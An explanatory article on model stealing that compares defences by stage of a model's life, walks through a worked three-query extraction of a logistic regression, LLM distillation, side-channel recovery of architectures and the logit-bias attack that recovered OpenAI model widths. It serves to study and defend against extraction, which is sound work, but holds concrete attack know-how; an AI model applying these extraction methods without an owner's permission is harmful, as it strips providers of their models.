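# Choosing a defence against model stealing: detecting extraction, attributing copies and preventing useful theft

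## What is model stealing, and what can a defence do about it?

Model stealing, also called model extraction, is the copying of a machine learning model without its owner's permission. The attacker may copy the model's behaviour, learned parameters or design. Asokan's *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses* defines it broadly as deriving a model from someone else's without the owner's consent. Attackers usually steal a model to avoid much of what the owner paid for data, labelling, expertise and computing time.

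Owners often keep valuable models on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that takes an input and returns the model's answer. Firewalls and secure hardware can stop an intruder from stealing the model's files, but they can't stop a customer from sending inputs and using the answers to rebuild the model. Most research on model stealing concerns such customers. Researchers call the model under attack the target model. The attacker's model is the copy, which papers also call a substitute, surrogate or student.

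### What an attacker may want

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to steal. Some attackers want exact properties of the target model: its architecture (the number, type and arrangement of layers in a neural network), its learned parameters, or the settings used to train it. Others only want a copy that behaves like the target, even if it works differently inside.

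*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) points out that many different sets of weights give identical answers. In a common type of network, doubling everything that flows into a neuron and halving the weights on what flows out leaves the answer to every input unchanged. Querying a model can therefore yield at best a functionally equivalent copy, one that agrees with the target on every possible input. The paper also constructs small networks for which even this is infeasible, because the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the network's width.

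Attackers who settle for copying a model's behaviour can measure success in two ways. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the copy is correct. Fidelity is the share on which the copy gives the same answer as the target, correct or not. If the target labels a photograph of a wolf "husky", an accurate copy answers "wolf" and a faithful one answers "husky". The two aims conflict whenever the target makes mistakes. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) noted in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that a copy can even predict the truth better than the target while matching the target poorly.

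The attacker's motive determines whether accuracy or fidelity matters. An attacker who wants a free substitute for a paid service needs accuracy. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a private copy for preparing further attacks on the target, such as adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that cause a wrong answer) and tests of whether a given record was in the training data. This attacker needs fidelity, because a weakness in the copy is useful only if the target shares it.

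A trained copy tends to fall short of perfect fidelity to its target. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies on one target's answers about small pictures of clothing, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Fidelity reached about 93.4% on ordinary test images but was 67.1% on images altered to fool the target. Randomness in training alone accounts for a good part of the shortfall from perfect fidelity, so a more careful attacker could not have eliminated it.

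### How a query attack proceeds

An attacker can reach a target through side channels or through queries. Side channels are information that leaks while a model runs, such as timing, memory use or power draw, and an attacker needs some access to the machine to read them. A query attack needs only an account and usually has four steps.

The attacker first chooses the queries. Inputs that resemble the target's training data work best, but unrelated or artificial inputs can also work if the attacker sends more of them. In the figures that Oliynyk and colleagues collected, an attack with real photographs used 60,000 queries to copy a target with 78.8% accuracy, and the copy reached 76.2%. An attack that generated all its own images used 20 million queries on a different target, with 95.5% accuracy, and its copy reached 88.1%. The comparison is rough because the targets differ, but the second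 attack used more than 300 times as many queries. Attackers can also reduce the number of queries by picking inputs for which the unfinished copy's predictions are least certain.

The attacker then collects the model's answers. An API may return only the most likely label, a label with a confidence score, or a probability for every class. The attacker learns more from each query when the API returns more detail. The number of queries an attacker can send is called the query budget, and it depends on the attacker's money and patience and on the provider's limits.

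The attacker then trains the copy on these inputs, using the target's answers in place of the usual human labels. The copy can have a different architecture from the target, as long as it takes the same inputs and gives the same form of output. The attacker also doesn't need to query the target on every training image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, Jagielski and colleagues queried the target on only about 250 images and used the rest unlabelled to train the copy. The copy reached 87.98% accuracy, compared with 95.75% for a target whose owner had 50,000 labelled images.

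Last, the attacker evaluates the copy on fresh inputs. The attacker needs the right answers to measure accuracy but only the target's answers to measure fidelity, though getting the target's answers may take more queries. If the copy is too weak and some budget remains, the attacker goes back to choosing queries.

### An example with three queries

For simple models the attacker can skip training and solve for the parameters directly. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the sum into a probability. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂, and bias b, the probability p of the first class satisfies

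log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The left side is the log-odds, which anyone can compute from p, and the right side is linear in the unknowns w₁, w₂ and b. Each exact probability therefore gives the attacker one linear equation, and three suitable equations determine all three unknowns.

Suppose the owner's secret values are w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and b = 0.5. The attacker asks about three points (probabilities here to four decimals):

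| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, so the attacker now has a copy of the model. Any three query points will work unless they lie on one line, in which case the third equation adds no new information.

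The attack takes d + 1 queries for a model with d inputs, regardless of how much data the owner trained it on. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average across their test models, which would have cost less than $0.10 on Google's platform at the time. They also trained their own models on Amazon's service and used a related attack to recover one of them, a classifier of handwritten digits, with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

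Returning less detailed answers does not reliably stop this attack. If the API in the example rounds its probabilities to two decimals, the same three queries give w₁ ≈ 1.95, w₂ ≈ −0.98 and b ≈ 0.49, and the line that separates the two classes hardly moves. Returning only a label hinders the attacker more, because the attacker then learns only which side of the line each point lies on. Tramèr and colleagues still extracted close copies from labels alone, though the more complex models took up to 100 times as many queries.

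### What changes with language models

Attackers copy a large language model's behaviour rather than solving equations for all its weights. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, judge complete recovery of the weights impractical at billions of parameters, although partial recovery is possible. To copy behaviour, attackers use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Typically the attacker collects prompts, records the target's responses and fine-tunes an existing model on the pairs. The existing model can already write, and it gains skill at particular tasks from the target's responses.

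The answers also carry far more information than a class label. A response may run to hundreds of words, and if the target writes out its reasoning, it shows how to break a problem into parts as well as the answer. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes such reasoning traces as an especially rich training signal. According to TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts*, Google reported a cluster of more than 100,000 prompts from attackers trying to make its Gemini model reveal its reasoning.

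Libon and colleagues distinguish the query budget from the data budget, which is the number of distinct prompts the attacker has. Older work on classifiers rarely needed this distinction. Good prompts are hard to write in bulk, but a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. An attacker with more queries than prompts can therefore ask again wherever the first answer was wrong and keep the better answer.

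Fidelity becomes harder to measure because two good answers to the same question may share few words. It also matters less than task performance to an attacker who wants a capable product.

Distillation is an ordinary technique that becomes stealing when it is done without permission. Providers forbid distillation in their terms of service, but *DistillGuard* (2026), a benchmark of distillation defences, treats a distillation query as indistinguishable from a legitimate one at the API. This is persuasive for a single query but less so for a long series, where volume and coordination between accounts may reveal the attacker.

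### What a defence changes for the attacker

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes an attacker who sends queries q₁ to qₙ to the target model, collects the responses r₁ to rₙ, and trains a copy on the pairs. To defend the model, its owner can watch the queries, alter the responses, or examine the finished copy.

A detection monitor inspects queries or accounts for signs of extraction and raises an alarm. An alarm can shorten the attack, but only if the owner acts on it, and the answers already sent remain as useful to the attacker as before. The three-query attack above gives a monitor almost nothing to inspect, whereas an attack of 20 million queries leaves plenty of time to detect it and respond.

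Attribution means linking a set of queries to the party that sent them, or linking a copy to the model it came from. Testing whether a suspect model derives from the target is called ownership verification. The owner may look for a watermark, which is a secret signal placed in the model or its outputs, or for a fingerprint, which is a property the target already had that carries over to copies. Attribution does not make the copy work less well, but it makes selling or publishing it risky. An attacker who keeps the copy private has little to fear from ownership verification, because the owner must suspect a particular model and have some access to it.

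Prevention means giving the attacker less for their money. The owner returns less detail or distorts the answers, so that the attacker needs more queries or ends up with a worse copy. The drawback is that honest customers may receive the same degraded answers.

Oliynyk and colleagues call detection and ownership verification reactive, because detection responds to an attack under way and verification usually responds to a past one. They call prevention proactive. Watermarks count as reactive even though the owner must insert them before the theft, because the label depends on when a defence takes effect. A watermark does nothing to the attacker until somebody tests a suspect model for it. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) likewise classes watermarks and fingerprints as checks after the fact that do not prevent distillation. The same technique can serve a proactive or a reactive defence.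 For example, the trace-rewriting paper describes altering a model's responses for two separate purposes, to spoil the copy's training and to plant a watermark in it.

Other authors define these terms differently. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) also treats watermarking and fingerprinting as reactive, but it uses "proactive" for techniques such as access control, which make a model useless to anyone without authorisation. The paper covers a wider problem, including customers who obtain a model lawfully and then break the licence. Access control suits that case but helps less against extraction through an API, where the attacker may hold a valid account. The paper also uses "fingerprint" differently, to mean a mark the owner embeds to trace which recipient leaked a model.

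### How poor a copy is poor enough?

A defence can succeed without stopping the theft. Oliynyk and colleagues write that success is "not a binary state", since lowering a copy's fidelity may be enough to make it useless. The natural test is to compare the copy with what the attacker could have built without the target. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier that was trained on a billion photographs and had 84.2% accuracy on a 1,000-class benchmark. Their best copy, trained on the target's answers for about 130,000 images, reached 64.5%. The same method reached 62.5% with the benchmark's own public labels. A defence that removed this gain of two percentage points would have made the attack pointless, even though the copy would still have been right most of the time.

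An inaccurate copy can still be useful to an attacker. In an early attack that Oliynyk and colleagues tabulate, copies matched their targets on only 61% to 89% of inputs but were excellent for preparing further attacks, since 96% to 97% of the adversarial examples made with them also fooled the target. The survey also describes a scheme in which the attacker runs a rival service on a mediocre copy and pays to query the target only when the copy is unsure.

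Whether a defence is good enough therefore depends on the attacker. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, may get a good copy even when a naive attacker gets a bad one. Libon and colleagues recommend that every evaluation state the attacker's query budget, data budget and means of interacting with the API.

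## Which defences are still possible at each stage of a model's life?

A defence must be strong enough for the attacker the owner faces, and it must still be possible at the model's current stage. Some defences must be built in during training, while others need something that exists only later, such as customers' queries or a suspect copy. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, write that the methods are so scattered that practitioners find it hard to choose one for their circumstances.

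### The 2023 selection guide

The survey by Oliynyk and colleagues includes a decision tree meant to help readers choose a defence. Its first split is between reactive and proactive defences.

The choice of reactive defence depends on what the owner wants to find out. The guide suggests a monitor for an attack under way, and a watermark or fingerprint for a suspect model already in circulation.

The choice of proactive defence depends on which asset needs protection and whether the owner can still influence training. To protect the architecture, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend changing it so that an attacker recovers a different design. An owner who controls training can distil the original model into a network with a different structure. If the model is already finished, the owner can add redundant layers that leave its answers unchanged.

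Which of the survey's methods can protect a model's behaviour or learned parameters depends on whether the owner can still change how the model is trained. If so, the owner can train from scratch rather than from public weights, or train several models that disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Once the model is finished, the owner can alter inputs before they reach the model, alter answers before customers see them, or return only a label.

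Oliynyk and colleagues warn that watermarks and fingerprints are useless if the attacker never makes the copy public, and that a monitor may raise the alarm only when the attacker already has the model. Monitoring is therefore the only reactive defence against an attacker who keeps the copy private, and it fails if it detects the attack too late.

The guide's labels, "proactive" and "reactive", don't always mean the same thing in other papers. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) applies both to defences that alter the model's answers. It calls a defence "proactive" if the owner alters every answer and "reactive" if the owner alters answers only after detecting an attack. In the guide's terms, the second kind is a reactive monitor that triggers a proactive defence.

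### What each stage leaves open

The guide has one question about timing, whether training is still an option. Dividing the model's life into more stages shows when each of the other defences stops being possible.

| Stage | Still open | Closed, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Training from scratch; diverse ensembles; training that makes the model hard to distil; watermarks embedded in training | Nothing for good, but monitors and ownership tests have nothing to examine yet |
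| After training, before release | Light fine-tuning; changes to the architecture; a search for fingerprints; the choice of how much detail the API returns | Defences that need a full training run, unless the owner pays for another one |
| While the model is served | Monitors; altered inputs and answers; watermarks planted in the answers | Protection for answers already sent, because the attacker has them |
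| After the weights are out | Tests for watermarks and fingerprints that the weights already contain | Monitors and altered answers, because holders of the weights run the model themselves |
| After a suspect copy appears | Fingerprint tests; watermark tests, if the owner planted a watermark in time | Prevention of this theft; new watermarks, because the copy learned from older answers |

An owner at the first stage can still use every defence further down the table, so waiting adds no options. The main decision at that stage is whether the benefits of defences that act only during training outweigh their drawbacks.

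### Training from scratch

Most developers build an image or text classifier by transfer learning, in which they download a network that somebody else has trained on a large public collection and adapt it to their own task. An attacker can download the same network. The copy then starts with much of what the target has learned, and the attacker needs the target's answers only for the rest.

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, showed how much it helps an attacker to start from a public pretrained language model. They attacked systems built on BERT, one such model, for tasks such as answering questions about a passage. An attacker who also started from a model of this kind could use random sequences of words as queries, with some adjustment for each task. For a few hundred dollars, the attacker could make a copy that performed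 only slightly worse than the target. Krishna and colleagues say the shift to transfer learning made the attack feasible.

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) examined Knockoff nets, an attack that copies image classifiers without any knowledge of the target, its training data or even what its classes mean. The copies of five targets reached accuracies between 53.5% and 94.8%. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the attack worked well even when the copy had a different architecture, as long as both models started from pretrained networks.

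The obvious remedy is to remove the shared starting point. In the original Knockoff nets experiments, the targets were pretrained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, and the attacker also drew queries from it. Oliynyk and colleagues report that the attack was less successful when Atli's team trained two targets from scratch, with architectures chosen for their subject matter. When Krishna's team tried the same remedy on a text model, their copy's score also fell.

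This evidence is weak. The image test changed the architecture along with the starting weights, so it doesn't show which change hindered the attacker. Training from scratch also deprives the owner of the benefit of pretraining, which matters most to owners with little data of their own. And *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), by the three researchers who wrote the guide, found that training from scratch did not protect image classifiers after all. The advice adds little for companies that build large language models anyway, since they usually train from scratch already and the attacker starts from a different model whose weights are public.

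### Ensembles that disagree on unfamiliar inputs

Attackers rarely have the owner's training data, so many of their queries are unlike the data the target was trained on. In 2021, Kariyappa and colleagues used this difference to build a defence called the Ensemble of Diverse Models. The owner trains several models for the same task so that they all classify familiar inputs accurately but give different answers from one another on unfamiliar inputs.

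Suppose three such models recognise handwritten digits. They all label a clear 7 as "7", but they might label a patch of random noise as "3", "8" and "1". An honest customer who sends digits never notices that there is more than one model. But an attacker who sends noise gets labels that follow no single rule, so a copy trained on them is less accurate on real digits.

Oliynyk and colleagues list this defence as successful against Knockoff nets but of limited effect against two other attacks. This is to be expected, because the models agree wherever the attacker's queries resemble the training data. An honest customer with unusual inputs may also get an arbitrary answer.

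The ensemble also requires the owner to store several models instead of one. *Defense against Model Extraction Attack by Bayesian Active Watermarking* (Wang, Wu and Huang, 2024) gives this as a reason why the approach is impractical. The extra storage may not matter much for a small image classifier, but it probably rules out the defence for a model that needs a whole rack of processors.

### Teachers that are hard to distil

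A classifier that returns probabilities reveals more than its chosen class. If it gives a picture of a cat 90% for "cat", 8% for "dog" and 2% for "lorry", a copy learns from that one answer that cats look more like dogs than like lorries. Much of distillation's efficiency comes from these small probabilities.

*Undistillable* (2021) describes a way to train a "nasty teacher", a model that classifies nearly as well as a normal one but misleads any model that learns from its probabilities. The cat picture might now get 90% for "cat", 1% for "dog" and 9% for "lorry". The top answer is still right, but the copy wrongly learns that the cat looks more like a lorry than a dog.

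In simplified form, the owner trains the teacher T to minimise

CE(T(x), y) − ω · KL(T(x), A(x))

CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when T gives a high probability to the correct label y, so this term keeps the model accurate. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A is a second network, which the paper calls the adversarial counterpart. Because of the minus sign, training drives T's probabilities away from A's. The weight ω sets the importance of disruption relative to accuracy. A temperature setting flattens the probabilities inside the KL term so that the small ones count for more.

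The protection did not hold up well. A nasty teacher was meant to be one from which no student could learn, but about a year later *Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) presented two ways of learning from one. On standard datasets, these increased what a copy learned by 68.63% in the best case. The paper also proposes an improved defence based on what the attacks exposed.

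The method also offers little protection against the simple attack of training on labels alone, because it deliberately leaves the top answer correct.

Later training-time defences focus on the attacker's unfamiliar queries instead. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) trains the target model so that learning from its answers leads an attacker's copy away from what the attacker needs. This adds no computation when the model answers. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes several related defences. Beowulf adds dummy classes during training to reshape the boundaries between the real ones, and MeCo trains the target on deliberately disturbed inputs so that it resists attackers who generate all their own queries. The owner applies these defences once, during training, and can then serve the model at normal speed, but an owner whose model is already trained has to repeat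 the whole training run to add one.

### Fine-tuning a finished model

Bayesian active watermarking, the method of Wang and colleagues, is meant to get the same effect without that second training run. The watermark is a random pattern, the same size as the input image, that the owner adds to each query before it reaches the model. The name is confusing because a watermark normally helps to prove a theft, whereas this one is meant to spoil the copy and identifies nobody. In the guide's terms, it is therefore a proactive defence.

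A small extra network, with less than 1% as many parameters as the target, generates the patterns. The owner fine-tunes the target and trains the small network together. Writing V(x) for the target's answer to input x, and w for the random pattern, the aim is to maximise the sum of two averages:

- over familiar inputs, log P(y | x + w), the log-probability of the correct label y when the pattern is present;
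- over unfamiliar inputs, KL(V(x) ‖ V(x + w)), the change that the pattern causes in the answer.

The pattern should make no difference to honest customers and as much difference as possible to attackers. The owner doesn't have the attacker's queries to practise on, so a generator produces artificial images to stand in for them. Once the model is on sale, the owner adds a freshly drawn pattern w to every query x and returns V(x + w) to the customer.

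Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with an attacker who generated 20 million queries and received full probabilities. Without a defence, the attacker's best copy reached 87.36% accuracy. MeCo reduced that to 51.68% and the new method to 46.57%, while the target's accuracy fell only from 94.91% to 94.31%. The new method added 87% less training overhead than MeCo. Running the defended model on the test data took about 6 seconds, compared with 107 and 224 seconds for two methods that compute a distortion separately for each answer.

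In another test, an attacker who knew the defence in detail trained ten models with the same fine-tuning objective, used them to estimate the average pattern, and added that estimate to the copy's inputs. The copy improved from 46.57% to 52.68%, still far below the undefended figure.

The defence reduced the copy's accuracy less when the attacker saw only labels. The best copy fell from 84.67% to 73.93%, a loss of about 11 points instead of 41. The two attacks differ in more than the form of the answers, but an attacker who can choose would clearly pick the one that ends at 74%, so an owner shouldn't treat the 46.57% as a limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

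All of this also assumes that attackers send unfamiliar inputs. Wang and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because owners keep training data confidential and most published attacks work this way. They report gains of more than six points in many cases even when the attacker's images resembled the training data. They also prove a lower bound on how much worse the copy does than the target on familiar inputs. The bound rises with the change that the pattern causes on unfamiliar inputs, but it gets looser as the attacker's queries become less like the training data. They acknowledge that their target models were not large, and none of the tests involved a language model.

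### Once the model is in use

After release, the possible defences depend on who runs the model. While the owner runs it, every query and answer passes through the owner's systems. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences for language models. None of them acts while the attacker trains the copy, because training happens on the attacker's own machines. After that, the owner can act only if the finished copy turns up.

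To watermark a model's answers, the owner plants a signal while serving the model and later looks for it in the suspect copy. An owner who first considers watermarking after seeing a suspicious rival product is too late to plant the signal, and must use tests that need no preparation. One of these is DuFFin, which puts diagnostic questions to the suspect model and checks how closely its replies agree with those of the owner's model. Even these tests can depend on an earlier choice of training data. Oliynyk and colleagues describe a test of whether a suspect model learned from the owner's training data, which fails if that data is public because honest models trained on it also look stolen.

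Once the weights are released or leaked, the owner no longer controls queries and answers. Defences built into the weights still work, but they are much less useful. A nasty teacher still gives misleading probabilities, but anyone who has the weights already has a working model and needs distillation only to make a smaller one. Bayesian active watermarking protects a model only while the owner can add the patterns. Evidence of a model's origin remains useful. An owner who plans to publish the weights can embed a watermark first, but after an unexpected leak the owner can rely only on what was already in the model.

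### How far to trust the guide

The guide is a taxonomy that Oliynyk and colleagues drew from a literature review. They did not test whether owners who follow it end up better protected than those who don't. Their survey includes a table of published attacks against published defences, but most of its cells are empty. The table has only one result for training from scratch, from the team that proposed it as a defence against Knockoff nets. All the results for diverse ensembles come from the paper that introduced the defence. Oliynyk and colleagues warn that a test's outcome may depend on whether the attack's inventors or the defence's inventors ran it, and that few researchers had yet considered adaptive attackers.

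Better records would help, but *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) found that there was still no standard way to design and evaluate attacks. A branch of the tree can therefore lead to a defence that worked once, under conditions unlike the owner's.

The guide also branches only on the owner's goal, the asset and the state of training, but results can depend just as much on the attack. Liu and colleagues tested query detectors against two ways of extracting a language model. Two of the detectors recognised an attack that generated its queries from templates and follow-up questions, but could barely distinguish ordinary traffic from an attack that drew its queries from a fixed pool of existing prompts. An owner who followed the guide to "monitor" and used either detector would have had little protection against the second attack, and could not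 have known in advance which attack to expect.

The guide also fits language models poorly because most of the work on defending them came after it. The survey of language models by Zhao and colleagues includes defences that act during training, but the benchmark by Liu and colleagues has none. Its account of an attack starts when the attacker gathers queries, after the owner has finished training the model. Of its ten defences, three inspect queries, six modify answers and one examines only the finished copy. The guide's question about training still matters to the owner of a small classifier, but for language models, nearly all the defences with comparative test results act once the model is already taking queries.

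## How can an owner keep a model's architecture secret?

The selection guide recommends changing an architecture to hide it. An owner who wants to keep an architecture secret may care little about any one trained model. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that a thief can train a novel architecture on new data for a task the owner never considered. An attacker who knows the architecture can also construct adversarial examples more easily. For a language model, competitors can use the width and number of layers to estimate the model's size and what it costs to run.

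### What a running model gives away

A side-channel attacker watches the machine while the model runs. The architecture determines which calculations the machine performs, in what order and at what size, so watching them can reveal the architecture even if the attacker never sees the model's files.

An attacker can learn about a model's architecture by watching the cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same machine often share. Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018), in *Cache Telepathy*, used it to observe matrix multiplications, which make up much of a neural network's computation. The architecture determines the number of multiplications and the sizes of the matrices, and both leave traces in the cache. For VGG, a well-known image network, these traces cut the number of possible architectures from more than 10³⁵ to 16.

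Traffic between a processor and its memory reveals similar information. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an attack that recovered the architecture of an image network from the pattern of memory accesses, although the chip kept its memory in a protected area. In another attack, the attackers rebuilt the whole model, including the weights, from unencrypted data sent between a computer and its graphics processor (GPU).

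Measuring a chip's power draw or electromagnetic emissions usually requires instruments close to it. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, reports that convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image, produce a repeating pattern with characteristic peaks in the recordings, while some other operations produce sharp spikes or smooth curves. In simple models, an attacker can count the layers from the repetitions and estimate filter sizes from how long each step takes. Counting layers is harder on chips that perform many calculations at once.

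Such chips seem to protect the weights better than the architecture. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) summarises an attack on a highly parallel chip that used electromagnetic recordings to recover the architecture. The attack recovered the weights only for the simplest filters, those with one input and one output channel. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) also argues that extracting weights through power analysis is harder than people think.

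Researchers have since attacked newer hardware. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) combined electromagnetic and timing signals to tell image networks apart on a small GPU meant for devices. *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (2025) targeted the settings of the AI chip itself. *MoEcho* (2025) examined mixture-of-experts language models, which send each piece of text to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. On an NVIDIA GPU, one side channel revealed how much work each expert did and another revealed the order in which the experts ran. The attack was designed to compromise users' privacy, so it shows that these models leak information while running, but not that anyone can reconstruct a secret design from those leaks.

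It is hard to say how much an owner should fear side-channel attacks. Oliynyk and colleagues found that the evidence on them was mostly anecdotal, with few dependable measurements. Some attacks also only pick the target's architecture from a list of candidates. One identified two well-known architectures from among 13 candidates, which is much easier than reconstructing an unpublished design.

### Guessing the design from the answers

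An attacker with no access to the machine running a model can try to infer its architecture by comparing its answers with those of models whose designs are known. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers trained 10,000 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, varying the number of layers, type of neuron and training method. They then trained another model to predict these settings from a network's answers to chosen inputs. It predicted a setting correctly 80.1% of the time on average, compared with 34.9% for guessing.

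Building the library took 40 days of GPU time, even for such small networks. The attack also recognises only settings in the library, so it works worst on truly new designs, which owners have the most reason to hide.

### Changing the model

The first of three published ways to change the model is to replace it with a simpler one. Xu, Su and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *DeepObfuscation* for image classifiers that run on customers' devices, where an attacker can take the software apart. Most of the valuable design in such a classifier is in its feature extractor, the layers that turn an image into a list of features before the last layer picks a class. The owner trains a shallow network to reproduce the extractor's output, using the correct labels to compensate for errors. A deep extractor is hard to imitate in one step, so the owner first replaces each block of layers separately and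 then replaces the resulting chain as a whole.

The customer receives only the shallow network, so neither inspecting the device nor measuring its side channels can reveal the original design. Xu and colleagues reduced three well-known architectures, one with more than a hundred layers, to a few layers each. The shallow replacements lost no accuracy on CIFAR-10 and took 51% to 84% less time to run.

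Xu and colleagues also hoped that a shallow network would be a poor starting point for thieves who wanted to retrain it for another task, but the effect was small. On a task with 100 classes, retraining the original GoogLeNet gave 66.5% accuracy and retraining its shallow replacement gave 63.59%. In a similar experiment, a GoogLeNet trained from scratch reached only 58.49%. A thief with the replacement would therefore keep more than half of the benefit of stealing the original. A thief who wants the model for its original task gets a faster one that is just as accurate.

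*Bident Structure for Neural Network Model Protection* (Lin, Fang and Shi, 2020) proposes training a network with two branches that receive the same input and merge their outputs near the end. One branch runs normally, while the other runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor whose memory other programs can't read. An attacker who obtains only the exposed branch still lacks the protected branch.

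The tests covered only handwritten digits. All the two-branch networks reached 99% accuracy, though most needed more training than the ordinary network, up to 27 passes through the data instead of 10. Lin and colleagues estimated the overhead of running the networks from the number of layers and did not determine how much the exposed branch reveals. This matters to an owner who wants to hide the architecture, because if the two branches have the same structure, the exposed one shows the hidden one's design and only the hidden weights stay secret.

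The third method adds layers that pass their input on almost unchanged. *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, 2020) proposes it as a defence against query attacks on networks built from ReLU neurons, which output zero until their input becomes positive. Each neuron therefore switches on at a boundary in the space of possible inputs. An attacker who locates these boundaries can work out the weights and in some cases the architecture.

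The owner inserts a small network between two existing layers and trains it to pass on its input nearly unchanged. This adds false boundaries that the attacker has to separate from the real ones. If the inserted network copied its input perfectly, it would be useless, because the false boundaries could lie where the attacker never looks or right beside the real ones. Chabanne and colleagues train it to add a little fixed noise to avoid this.

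In most tests on handwritten digits, the protection changed accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points, though in one test accuracy fell from 99.11% to 96.64%. The researchers didn't run an extraction attack on the protected network. As an indirect measure, they tested it on adversarial examples made for the original and found that, with one inserted network, 12% to 39% no longer fooled it. This shows that some decision boundaries moved, but not how many more queries an attacker would need. The researchers leave protection against side channels to whoever builds the system.

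### Protecting the machine

An owner could run the whole model in a trusted execution environment without changing its architecture, but these environments can be slow and short of memory. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which neural network operations ran 50 times slower in such an environment, and a system for small devices that offered only 7 MB of protected memory. One workaround disguises the matrices and sends them to the faster, unprotected processor for multiplication. The protected environment and the processor must then exchange data constantly, and this overhead grows with the number of neurons. Another workaround loads the model into protected memory one part at a time.

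In *TBNet* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues still judged that existing solutions either protected too little or slowed the model too much, and proposed another two-branch design. Isolation also leaks information in a way that faster hardware won't prevent. In the memory-access attack described above, the protected area hid the data but not the pattern in which the chip fetched it.

Oliynyk and colleagues reported a large gap in defences designed specifically against side channels. Owners mostly relied on ordinary security, such as strict access control and dedicated machines. These measures may be enough to stop cache attacks on a model that a company serves from its own data centre, because such attacks need a program running on the same machine as the target. They do little to protect a model inside a phone or a car, where the attacker may own the hardware.

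More specific defences have begun to appear. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes adding side-channel protection to Edge TPUs, which are AI chips for small devices. *CloakLM* (2026) obscures how a language model on a server is laid out in GPU memory, so that stolen memory contents are harder to use.

### What commercial language models revealed

Customers of a language model usually have no physical access to the hardware, but in 2024 two teams showed that they could learn part of a model's design through ordinary interfaces. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the width of several OpenAI models and, for some, the weights of the last layer.

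A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes an internal list of numbers **h**, whose length d is the model's width (the "hidden dimension"). The last layer multiplies **h** by a matrix **W** to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

**z** = **W** **h**

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but the model's width, d, is typically a few thousand, so the list of scores has only d degrees of freedom. If d is 2 and the vocabulary has five tokens, for example, every answer is a list of five scores, but once an attacker has two independent lists, every further list is a weighted sum of those two. The attacker can therefore find the width by counting the independent lists. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on an open model of width 2,048, the count stopped growing at 2,048.

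No commercial interface returned all the scores, but several returned the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. Together, these two features were enough to reconstruct the full list of scores. OpenAI gave permission for the experiment and confirmed the widths.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
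|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI asked the team not to publish the last two widths. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently found the same weakness and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for under $1,000.

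The last layer is a small part of a commercial language model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. They also saw no immediate practical consequence of learning the last layer. But nobody had previously extracted precise information of this kind from such a model.

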